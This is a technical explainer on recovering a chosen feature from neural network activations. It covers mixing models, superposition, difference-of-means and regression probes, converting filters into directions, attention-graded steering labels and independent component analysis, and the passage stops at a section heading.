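# Extracting a chosen feature from neural network activations with a reference signal

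## Features as mixed signals, and what is ambiguous about recovering them

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activation at every layer, often several thousand numbers long. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, search these vectors for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog in a photograph, and its value varies from input to input. Individual numbers in an activation generally don't correspond to individual features, because one feature can shift thousands of numbers and many features can affect the same number.

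Extraction with a reference signal recovers a single feature that the investigator has chosen in advance. The investigator supplies a series of values that varies with the feature, such as human labels, and searches for the direction in the activations that best matches it. The approach comes from signal processing, where engineers face the same problem when several microphones each pick up a mix of several voices. How much a reference helps depends on how much is undetermined without one, and working that out requires a model of how the features mix.

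### The mixing model

The usual model is linear:

$$x = As + \varepsilon = s_1a_1 + s_2a_2 + \dots + s_da_d + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the activation, which has $m$ entries. Column $a_i$ of the matrix $A$ is a feature direction, the vector that the network adds to the activation when feature $i$ is present, and $s_i$ is the value of that feature on the current input. The term $\varepsilon$ collects noise and anything else the $d$ features leave out. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model with different letters. The vocabulary varies even more than the notation. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) points out that a source in signal processing is called a latent variable in statistics and a concept in psychology.

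A small experiment by Klindt and colleagues suggests that features can add up in this way even in a network built from nonlinear parts. They gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activations for the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave the same result. Over ten further examples, the effect was significant in the activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). A dozen sets of pictures is weak evidence for a claim about networks in general, so the linear model is best treated as an approximation that has held in the cases tested so far.

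Klindt and colleagues also argue theoretically that a network trained to classify ends up with activations that are a linear function of the features, if the map from features to activations is invertible and the training task depends on every feature. Their argument establishes that some matrix $A$ exists but doesn't determine which one.

### What the activations leave open

The investigator sees $x$ on as many inputs as desired, but never $A$ or $s$. Take any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $M$. Then

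$$As = (AM^{-1})(Ms)$$

so the directions $AM^{-1}$ with the values $Ms$ reproduce every activation exactly as well as the original pair. More data of the same kind cannot help. The choice has to come from assumptions about the features, or from information outside the activations.

Some ambiguities remain under nearly any assumption. Doubling a feature's direction vector and halving the feature's values leaves $x$ unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary. By convention, every feature is given a variance of one, which fixes the scale but not the sign. Reversing both the direction and the values also leaves $x$ unchanged, so a component that rises when a model refuses a request could just as well come out as one that falls. The order of the columns is arbitrary too, and this causes the most trouble in practice. A method that returns a thousand components doesn't label them, and nothing in the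 activations identifies component 317 as the one for French.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, up to listed exceptions. In *Position*, a paper on what interpretability results can support, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term equivalence class for a set of answers that the evidence cannot distinguish. Their standard example of a class that theorists accept is a set of answers that differ only in the order and scale of the features.

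Rotation is much less innocent. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has variance one. This excludes most choices of $M$, but it lets through every orthogonal matrix $Q$, that is, every rotation, with or without a reflection. The new values $Qs$ are again uncorrelated with variance one. Leaving noise aside, the covariance of the activations is $AA^\top$, and it stays where it was:

$$(AQ^\top)(AQ^\top)^\top = AQ^\top QA^\top = AA^\top$$

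An example with two features in two dimensions shows the ambiguity. The first feature is "the text is in French", with direction (2, 0), and the second is "the text is about cooking", with direction (1, 1). Rotating the feature values by 45 degrees gives another possible account of the activations. Its first component is the French value plus the cooking value, and its second is the cooking value minus the French value, each divided by √2.

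| | Original account | Rotated account |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | (2.12, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Values for a text one unit above average in French, average in cooking | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Resulting activation | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Variances of the two coordinates, and their covariance | 5, 1 and 1 | 5, 1 and 1 |

Nobody would ask for a "French plus cooking" feature, but variances and correlations give no reason to prefer the original account.

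Whitening makes the remaining freedom easy to see. It is a linear change of coordinates after which all directions have unit variance and are uncorrelated. If there are as many features as dimensions and no noise, the whitened activation is

$$z = (AA^\top)^{-1/2}x = Rs$$

with $R$ orthogonal. The stretching and skewing in $A$ have gone, and an unknown rotation or reflection is all that separates $z$ from the feature values. Counting gives the size of the gap. $A$ has $d^2$ entries and the covariance supplies $d(d+1)/2$ equations, which leaves $d(d-1)/2$ free angles: one for two features, and 8,386,560 for 4,096 of them. Independent component analysis closes this gap by asking for full statistical independence where whitening asks only for zero correlation, though order and sign stay open even then.

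### More features than dimensions

The description so far allows $A$ to be square, but many researchers think it has far more columns than rows, because a network can benefit from representing more features than a layer has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which gave this idea its usual form, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress features into a layer with fewer dimensions than there were features, then reconstruct them. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the networks stored more features than the layer had dimensions, an arrangement called superposition.

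A space of $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ directions at right angles to each other, so in superposition some feature directions overlap. The overlap matters for anyone who wants to read a feature with an extraction filter, a vector $w$ whose dot product with the activation estimates the feature's value. Without noise the filter's output is

$$w^\top x = s_1(w^\top a_1) + s_2(w^\top a_2) + \dots + s_d(w^\top a_d)$$

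The filter $w$ reads feature 1 without interference only if it is orthogonal to every other feature direction. If those other directions span the whole space, only $w = 0$ is orthogonal to all of them, so any useful filter picks up some interference.

In an extreme case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that $x = s_1 - s_2$, where neither value is ever negative. If the two are rarely active together, a decoder that assigns the positive part of $x$ to the first feature and the negative part to the second is almost always right. Shi and colleagues report that as the features become sparser, this nonlinear decoder comes to explain practically all the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder still explains only half. They also report a similar gap for larger layers. A single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs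 a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once, whereas sparse optimization can work with a width roughly proportional to that number. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a hundred active features would require ten thousand dimensions for the linear map and a hundred for sparse optimization.

Superposition therefore adds a second difficulty to the unknown rotation. Even if $A$ is known, infinitely many value vectors $s$ give the same $x$, so picking one requires an assumption such as sparsity. Klindt and colleagues argue that, under suitable conditions, sparse coding can recover both the directions and the values up to reordering. Sparse autoencoders are the common practical version. These small networks rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary, though two training runs can yield different dictionaries.

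Superposition is different from polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. If the feature directions are orthogonal to each other but tilted relative to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to several features even though there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of the feature directions.

### What a reference signal adds

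A reference signal is a value that is available for every input and statistically related to the target feature, the feature the investigator wants to recover. The most familiar kind is a human label, such as an annotator's judgement that a comment is rude. A program can compute other signals directly from the text, such as its language or whether a token is part of a number. The signal can also come from the model's own output, such as whether it refused the prompt, or from an activation in a second network run on the same inputs. It doesn't have to equal the target feature, and even a noisy label qualifies if it agrees with the feature more often than chance.

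In the French and cooking example, suppose a reference has a correlation of 0.6 with French and 0 with cooking. Its correlations with the two components of the rotated account are then 0.42 and −0.42. The French direction correlates with the reference more strongly than any other direction the rotation allows, so the reference determines the angle, the order and the sign. It does not determine the scale, because rescaling a component doesn't change the strength of its correlation with the reference.

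The calculation assumes that the reference has zero correlation with cooking. Suppose instead that the annotators tend to mark recipes as French because of words like *sauté* and *julienne*, and the reference correlates at 0.6 with both features. The unwanted blend "French plus cooking" then has a correlation of 0.85, higher than either feature alone. Better statistics on the activations would not reveal the mistake. Joshi and colleagues describe a related limit for a sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the autoencoder will not recover either one separately.

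An investigator can use such outside information either tozpick the wanted component after decomposing the activations into as many components as the method will give, or to choose a feature in advance and recover only that. Shi and colleagues draw this distinction in their survey between sparse dictionaries, which are learned from unlabelled data, and supervised probes, which test whether a property named in advance can be read from the activations.

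Choosing a feature first leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. A filter for a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 of them, whereas a dictionary of 65,536 directions for the same layer has about 268 million. Recovering everything has one large advantage, which is that it can find features nobody thought to look for. But it still needs some kind of reference, because picking out component 317 as the feature of interest means comparing it with something, such as labels, a written description or a reader's impression of the texts on which it is most active.

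A good match with a reference also does not show much about how the network works. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features. Joshi and colleagues note that if a direction predicts refusal, then refusal can be decoded from the layer. The layer does not necessarily compute refusal.

### The dispute over neurons

The discussion so far assumes that features are mixed, which Nick Cammarata disputed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped build the case for superposition but now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. By "neuron" he means a single hidden unit of the network. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one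 main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He also interprets a famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1, long cited because it responded to both cat faces and car fronts, as a detector of a V shape. He explains other odd combinations by growth during training. For example, one neuron began with the letters "iy", moved on to "diy" and ended up covering "do it yourself".

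The result drew attention for its contrast with 2023, when a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the essay on his Substack thezvi, called it good work but denied that this was an "apples-to-apples jump". The 2023 figure came from a different model, GPT-2 XL, and older tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the rise must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both, and the figures do not separate the two. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google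 DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

Later work has made the claim more precise without settling it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single or dominant causal role. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases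 they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, since a neuron can do unrelated jobs on different occasions. In their example, a neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from a little-known group (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons that 23 open models need for each token. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is relevant to how many neurons one would have to read to follow a single prediction, but the paper did not test whether each neuron has one meaning, so the 90% figure has to be judged on other evidence.

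If Cammarata were right about every neuron, $A$ would be nearly diagonal for the hidden units. The neuron axes would fix the rotation, and finding a feature would mean finding its neuron and its pole, which is the earlier ambiguity of order and sign. But much work on feature directions concerns the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, and even clean neurons would be mixed there. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to that sum. This is the same mixing model with neurons in place of features, and its matrix is extremely wide. In GPT-2 XL, it maps 307,200 neurons to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions.

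A property that an investigator cares about may also have no neuron of its own. In a passage that thezvi reproduces, Cammarata treats "deception" as a first approximation to something with finer parts. The second post by Shone and Dunlap gives a practical measure of how neurons differ from the property of interest. They chose neurons for detecting harmful text by looking at the passages that activated each neuron, its description and its effect on the output, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

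## Finding a direction by averages and regression

The classifiers that usually beat Shone and Dunlap's chosen neurons learned from labelled examples. The common ways of computing a vector from such examples are a difference of means, least-squares regression and a logistic probe. All three are quick to compute, and papers often call any of the resulting vectors a "concept vector". However, a difference of means estimates the feature direction, while regression and the probe give an extraction filter, which can point in a quite different direction.

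### Difference of means

The investigator collects inputs with the feature and inputs without it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar x_{+} - \bar x_{-}$$

This needs a yes/no label for each input and nothing else. There are no settings to tune, and the formula works even with fewer inputs than dimensions. Substituting the mixing model shows what ends up in $v$ once the noise has averaged out:

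$$v = (\bar s_{1+} - \bar s_{1-})\,a_1 + (\bar s_{2+} - \bar s_{2-})\,a_2 + \dots$$

Every feature whose average differs between the groups contributes its direction to $v$. If only the target differs, $v$ points along $a_1$. If the French texts include more recipes than the English ones, $v$ also contains some of the cooking direction.

The choice of comparison group therefore matters a great deal. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters gave a model the prompt "Tell me about {word}" for each of 50 random words, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. All the prompts shared the same template, so the subtraction cancels the template's contribution.

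*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies the recipe to 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, with a baseline averaged over 100 unrelated nouns. The "with" group is a single prompt, so the vector for a word contains everything that sets that word apart from an average noun, possibly including its spelling or rarity. The cosine between two of these vectors (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.28. For random directions in the same 5,376-dimensional space, the standard deviation would be about 0.014, so many of the concept vectors overlap far more than they would by chance.

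### Regression and the logistic probe

Least squares accepts any numerical reference $r$, such as a rudeness score from 0 to 10. It finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize the average of $(r - w^\top x - b)^2$. The solution is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}c, \qquad \Sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(x), \quad c = \mathrm{Cov}(x, r)$$

where $c$ holds the covariance of the reference with each entry of the activation. If the reference is a yes/no label coded as 1 and 0, and a share $p$ of the inputs are yes, then $c = p(1-p)\,v$. So $c$ is the difference of means up to scale, and regression differs from it only in the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$, which turns the vector away from directions where the activations vary a lot for other reasons.

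That factor is also why regression needs more data. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer inputs than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and in general infinitely many filters reproduce the training reference exactly. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$ with $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the filter's direction approaches that of $c$. Heavily penalized regression on yes/no labels therefore gives nearly the same direction as a difference of means.

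A logistic probe models the probability that the label is yes:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

There is no closed formula for $w$, so a computer adjusts $w$ and $b$ step by step until the observed labels are as probable as possible. The standard version needs yes/no labels. If some plane separates the two groups perfectly, it also needs a penalty on large weights, because the weights would otherwise grow without limit. Such a plane nearly always exists when there are thousands of dimensions and a few hundred inputs. If the activations in both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, the probe and least squares converge on the same direction as data accumulate.

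### Reading a feature and adding it

A small example shows how far a filter can be from the direction it belongs to. Take two independent features with variance one and no noise, with directions

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

A filter that responds only to feature 1 must satisfy $w^\top a_1 = 1$ and $w^\top a_2 = 0$. The only solution is $w = (1, -0.75)$, which is about 37 degrees from $a_1$ (cosine 0.8). The second weight is large even though feature 1 does not affect the second coordinate. That coordinate measures feature 2, and the filter uses it to subtract feature 2's contribution from the first coordinate.

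Neither vector is a good substitute for the other. Using $a_1$ as a filter gives $s_1 + 0.6s_2$, which correlates with feature 1 at 0.86 where the proper filter reaches 1. The opposite mistake is adding $w$ to the activation in order to strengthen feature 1. In terms of the two directions,

$$w = 1.56\,a_1 - 0.94\,a_2$$

so the addition raises feature 1 and also suppresses feature 2, by more than half as much. This matters for steering, where researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its output. A probe's weights can be excellent for detecting a feature and still be the wrong thing to add.

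Superposition makes the filter less accurate, but it doesn't by itself bias the estimate of the feature's direction. Suppose we add a third independent feature with direction (−0.6, 0.8), so that three features share two dimensions. The covariance of the activations with $s_1$ is still (1, 0), so a clean reference still recovers the feature's direction. But no filter can now remove both of the other features, and the best linear filter's output correlates with $s_1$ at only 0.76.

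### Converting a filter into a direction

Brain imaging researchers ran into this problem when they read classifier weights as maps of where the brain processes something. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example with two measurement channels where only channel 1 differs between the experimental conditions. The best classifier still puts twice as much weight on channel 2, so anyone who read the weights as a map would look in the wrong place. Channel 2 gets this weight because it helps cancel noise in channel 1, which raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92.

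Their remedy is a conversion that needs only the filter and the covariance of the data. Let $\hat s = w^\top x$ be the filter's output, with the mean of $x$ already subtracted. Now look for the vector $a$ that describes how this output appears in the activations:

$$x = a\hat s + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. Multiply both sides by $\hat s$ and average. The last term drops out, which leaves $E[x\hat s] = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$. Since $\hat s = x^\top w$, the left side equals $E[xx^\top]w = \Sigma w$, and so

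$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

In the example with two features,

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the variance of the output is 1, so the conversion returns $a_1$ exactly. For several filters at once, collected as the columns of $W$, the formula becomes $A = \Sigma W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance of the outputs. It requires that no output be a linear combination of the others.

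The algebra holds for any linear filter, good or bad. It gives the direction that belongs to the filter's output, but whether that is the target feature's direction depends on what the filter extracted, as Haufe and colleagues stress. For least squares, $\Sigma w = \Sigma\Sigma^{-1}c = c$, so the conversion undoes the regression and returns the covariance with the reference, which for yes/no labels is the difference of means again. This covariance points along $a_1$ if the reference is uncorrelated with every other feature and with the noise. With a ridge penalty or a logistic loss, $\Sigma w$ no longer equals $c$ exactly.

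Correlated features break this condition even when the reference is perfect. Suppose $r = s_1$, but features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5 in the data. Regression still finds the filter (1, −0.75), which reads feature 1 without error, but the conversion returns $a_1 + 0.5a_2 = (1.3, 0.4)$. This result accurately describes how activations change as feature 1 rises in this dataset, where feature 2 tends to rise with it, but it isn't what the network adds for feature 1 alone. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity, keeps only the absolute value of each converted entry, partly because correlated sources can affect the sign.

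Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and 1,000 measurements each. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise the rest. Converted directions correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99, and so did the covariance with the label. The raw filters correlated with it at 0.44 without a penalty and at 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on the type of penalty. Dividing each covariance by the channel's standard deviation, which turns it into a correlation, lowered the match with the true direction to 0.87, because it shrinks the entries of channels where the distractor is strong. For the same reason, a direction computed from standardized activations should be converted back to the original units before it is added to a network.

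In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap in image networks. They added known features to the training images, such as a timestamp on 1% of melanoma photographs, and defined the true direction as the change in activation when the feature is added to an image. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a linear classifier were. As expected, the classifier was better at separating images with the feature from those without it. The comparison favours the difference of means to some extent, because averaging the changes over many images gives a difference of means between matched groups. But the effect of inserting a feature is the relevant standard for anyone who wants to add or remove it.

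They then retrained the networks with a penalty on using the timestamp direction. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the difference of means, but only to 0.55 with the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. A better estimate of the direction evidently doesn't guarantee that the timestamp's influence can be removed without side effects. In ResNet18, the timestamp's share barely moved, from 0.30 to 0.28. Accuracy on images that all carried a timestamp rose from 0.54 to 0.73, but accuracy on clean images dropped from 0.84 to 0.76.

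### What an impure reference does

So far the reference has mostly been clean, unlike the French labels that also followed recipes. Suppose the features are independent with variance one, and

$$r = 0.6s_1 + 0.3s_2 + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is unrelated to the activations and brings the variance of $r$ to one. The covariance with the activations is $c = 0.6a_1 + 0.3a_2$. If there are as many features as dimensions and the activations themselves are free of noise, the regression output is

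$$w^\top x = c^\top \Sigma^{-1} x = 0.6s_1 + 0.3s_2$$

The filter's correlation with the target feature is $0.6/\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.89$, higher than the reference's own correlation of 0.6. Regression averages out the noise in the labels, so a filter can be considerably more accurate than the labels it was fitted to. But regression cannot average out the part of the error that the activations can predict, such as feature 2.

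More data does not remove this limit. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of each coefficient from about 0.07 to about 0.007, but the coefficient of feature 2 still converges on 0.3, when the right value is zero. Testing on new inputs doesn't expose the problem either if the test uses the same kind of label. The blend scores higher than the pure target on such a test, because its correlation with the reference is 0.67 and the pure target's is only 0.6.

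Small correlations with other features also add up. If a reference correlates at 0.6 with the target and at 0.1 with each of 50 other independent features, the regression output correlates with the target at 0.65, hardly better than the reference itself. An investigator checking the features one at a time might well dismiss each 0.1 correlation as negligible.

Converting the filter doesn't help, because it returns $c$, which already contains the blend. With the directions from the earlier example, $c$ is (0.78, 0.24). Adding it raises feature 2 by half as much as feature 1, even though its cosine with $a_1$ is 0.96. The most direct remedy is to compare groups with equal proportions of recipes, so that cooking has the same average in both and drops out of the difference of means. This works only for features that the investigator has thought of. Removing the others takes a further assumption,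 such as the statistical independence that independent component analysis with a reference relies on.

### Attention as a graded reference

A yes/no label can also be too coarse. Researchers often create the "with" group by placing an instruction before each prompt, such as one to act like someone who is afraid of snakes, and label every such prompt 1. But the instruction should matter a lot if the prompt asks about the model's greatest fear and very little if it asks about the colour of the sky. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) replaces the 1 with a measurement taken from the model.

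The measurement uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model passes information between tokens. At every layer, each token takes a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. The graded label for a prompt is the total weight a chosen token gives to the instruction's tokens. Prompts without the instruction get a label of 0. Attention differs from layer to layer, so the labels do too.

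Their experiments used 512 concepts from a benchmark that Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. The concepts fall into five classes: fears, moods, fields of expertise, famous personas and "topophiles" (people who love a particular place). For each concept, the prompts were 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make it", half with the instruction and half without. Every prompt ended in the same four formatting tokens, and at each layer the method used the activations of whichever of the four attended most to the instruction.

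Davarmanesh and colleagues then compared yes/no and graded labels with two ways of finding the vector. One was penalized linear regression. The other was a recursive feature machine, a nonlinear method that fits a regression, measures which directions in the activations its predictions are most sensitive to, gives those directions more weight and fits again. The concept vector is the direction of greatest sensitivity. To score a vector, they added it to the model's activations, asked the model five questions, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer fitted the concept. The results for Llama-3.1-8b, a model with 8 billion parameters, were:

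| Concept class | Feature machine, yes/no | Feature machine, graded | Regression, yes/no | Regression, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7% | 91.5% | 34.1% | 76.2% |
| Topophiles | 77.9% | 95.6% | 31.0% | 84.2% |
| Personas | 62.7% | 93.6% | 39.6% | 80.0% |
| Experts | 78.6% | 96.5% | 52.7% | 81.2% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Average | 78.2% | 94.8% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

The choice of token accounts for part of the success. With yes/no labels and the fixed token used in earlier work, the feature machine averaged 49.3%. Each score is the best over several steering strengths, ten for the graded labels and six for the yes/no labels. The yes/no scores stayed much the same when tested over the wider range, so the difference in range seems not to have inflated the gain.

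A difference of means with yes/no labels reached 74.4%, far above regression with the same labels. This may be because regression returns a filter, while steering requires a direction. The small sample may also have contributed, since 400 prompts are very few for estimating a covariance in thousands of dimensions. The researchers did not try graded labels with the difference of means, whose formula needs two groups. The covariance $c$ is a natural extension of that formula and can be used with graded labels unchanged.

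The advantage did not hold for every larger model. With the original 400 prompts, graded labels raised the feature machine's average from 74.7% to 83.0% on Llama-3.3-70b but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% on Llama-3.1-70b. Tripling the number of prompts brought the graded score on Llama-3.1-70b up to 84.3%, about level with the 83.4% for yes/no labels. Graded labels may therefore need more data to work well, and the amount differs between models of the same size.

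The mixing model suggests why grading can help. Suppose the instruction raises the concept by an amount $g$ that varies between prompts, and also changes the activation by a fixed vector $b$, for instance because the model is now playing a role. If half the prompts carry the instruction, the difference of means is $\bar g a_1 + b$. If attention is proportional to $g$, the covariance with the graded label is proportional to

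$$\left(\bar g + \frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\bar g}\right)a_1 + b$$

When the instruction has its full effect ($g = 1$) on half of those prompts and none on the rest, the graded label raises the weight on $a_1$ from 0.5 to 1.5 but leaves $b$ unchanged. The role-playing therefore remains, and a judge who only checks whether the answers fit the concept would probably not notice it. Adding an instruction to play some other character to the comparison prompts would cancel much of $b$, just as the shared "Tell me about" template cancels in the introspection experiments.

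## Independent component analysis of activations

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined, using the shape of the distributions and no labels. ICA with a reference uses the same statistics to extract a single component.

### Why blends look more Gaussian

A sum of many independent variables tends towards a Gaussian distribution, even if none of the variables is Gaussian. A mixture of features therefore looks more Gaussian than the features themselves, so independent component analysis separates them by looking for the directions in which the activations look least Gaussian.

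Excess kurtosis puts a number on this. For a variable $y$ with mean zero and variance one, it is

$$\kappa(y) = E[y^4] - 3$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a variable that usually stays near its mean but occasionally lands far from it, as a rare feature does. A yes/no feature present on 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 95, and one present on 10% has 5.1.

Now blend several independent features into $y = q_1s_1 + q_2s_2 + \dots$, where the squared weights add up to one so that $y$ also has variance one. Multiplying out the fourth power gives

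$$\kappa(y) = q_1^4\kappa_1 + q_2^4\kappa_2 + \dots$$

The fourth powers of the weights add up to less than one unless a single feature has all the weight. A blend's excess kurtosis is therefore closer to zero than that of its most extreme feature. Suppose that French and cooking, the two features from the earlier example, each have an excess kurtosis of 10. Each component of the original account has an excess kurtosis of 10, while each component of the account rotated by 45 degrees has 10 × (¼ + ¼) = 5. Kurtosis therefore distinguishes the two accounts, even though their covariances are identical. An equal blend of a hundred such features would have an excess kurtosis of 0.1 and would be hard to distinguish from a Gaussian.

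Gaussian features are the exception. Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that rotating a set of independent Gaussian variables with equal variance does not change their joint distribution, so no statistic could recover the rotation.

### Comon's theorem

In 1994, Pierre Comon gave the classic statement of when ICA works. Suppose that $x = As$ without noise, that $A$ is invertible (so there are as many features as dimensions), and that the features are mutually independent with at most one Gaussian. Then any linear transformation of $x$ whose outputs are mutually independent recovers the features, up to their order, sign and scale.

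The proof uses a result from the 1950s by Darmois and Skitovich, that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. After whitening, the candidate outputs are $y = Cs$ for some orthogonal matrix $C$. If a column of $C$ has two nonzero entries, the corresponding feature appears in two outputs, so it has to be Gaussian. At most one feature is Gaussian, so every other column has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The remaining column is orthogonal to the others, so it also has a single nonzero entry. $C$ can therefore only reorder the features and flip some of their signs.

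The theorem requires distributions that are not Gaussian, a weaker condition than nonzero excess kurtosis. A yes/no feature present on about 21% of inputs is not Gaussian but has an excess kurtosis of zero, so a method that uses kurtosis alone cannot detect it. Forré also proves a version of the theorem that allows Gaussian noise, under the stricter condition that no feature contains a Gaussian part of its own. This version identifies the feature directions, but the output of any filter still contains noise.

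It is doubtful whether activations satisfy the theorem's conditions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that superposition would mean more features than dimensions, and that the features may not be independent. ICA can still work despite some dependence, though. Engineers use it to recover the firing of individual motor neurons from electrodes on the skin over a muscle, even though motor neurons share much of their input. The usual explanation, which Klotz and Rohlén (2025) report in *Revisiting convolutive blind source separation for identifying spiking motor neuron activity*, is that each neuron fires rarely, so a sum of several firing patterns still looks more Gaussian than any one of them, even when the patterns are somewhat dependent.

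### FastICA step by step

The most common algorithm is FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999. In its simplest form it finds one component at a time.

1. **Centre.** Subtract the average activation from every activation.
2. **Whiten.** Multiply by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Any unit vector $w$ now gives an output $w^\top z$ with variance one.
3. **Update.** Start from a random unit vector $w$ and compute
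$$w^{+} = E[z\,(w^\top z)^3] - 3w$$
where $E$ is the average over all inputs.
4. **Normalise.** Divide $w^{+}$ by its length, and go back to the update until the direction stops changing, apart from its sign.
5. **Remove what is already known.** The whitened feature directions are at right angles to each other. In the search for the next one, subtract from $w$ after every update its projection onto each direction $w_j$ found so far, then normalise:
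$$w \leftarrow w - \sum_j (w^\top w_j)\,w_j$$

The average in the update points in the direction in which the fourth moment of the output rises fastest. The search is quick because, with independent features and plenty of data, one update turns $q_i$, the weight of feature $i$ in the current output, into $\kappa_i q_i^3$. If two features have the same kurtosis and starting weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger falls from 0.75 to 0.42, then 0.075, then 0.0004, so after three updates the output contains almost none of the second feature.

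The same formula shows that the search ends on the feature for which $\sqrt{|\kappa_i|}\,|q_i|$ is largest at the start. Because the start is random, the investigator cannot control which feature that is.

If FastICA finds components one at a time, any error in an early direction carries over to the later ones. A parallel version updates all the directions together and then makes them orthogonal, which spreads the error more evenly. Both versions produce vectors $w$ for whitened activations. In the original coordinates, the extraction filter is $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$ and the feature direction is $\Sigma^{1/2}w$, which matches the conversion by Haufe and colleagues.

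### How outliers capture the search

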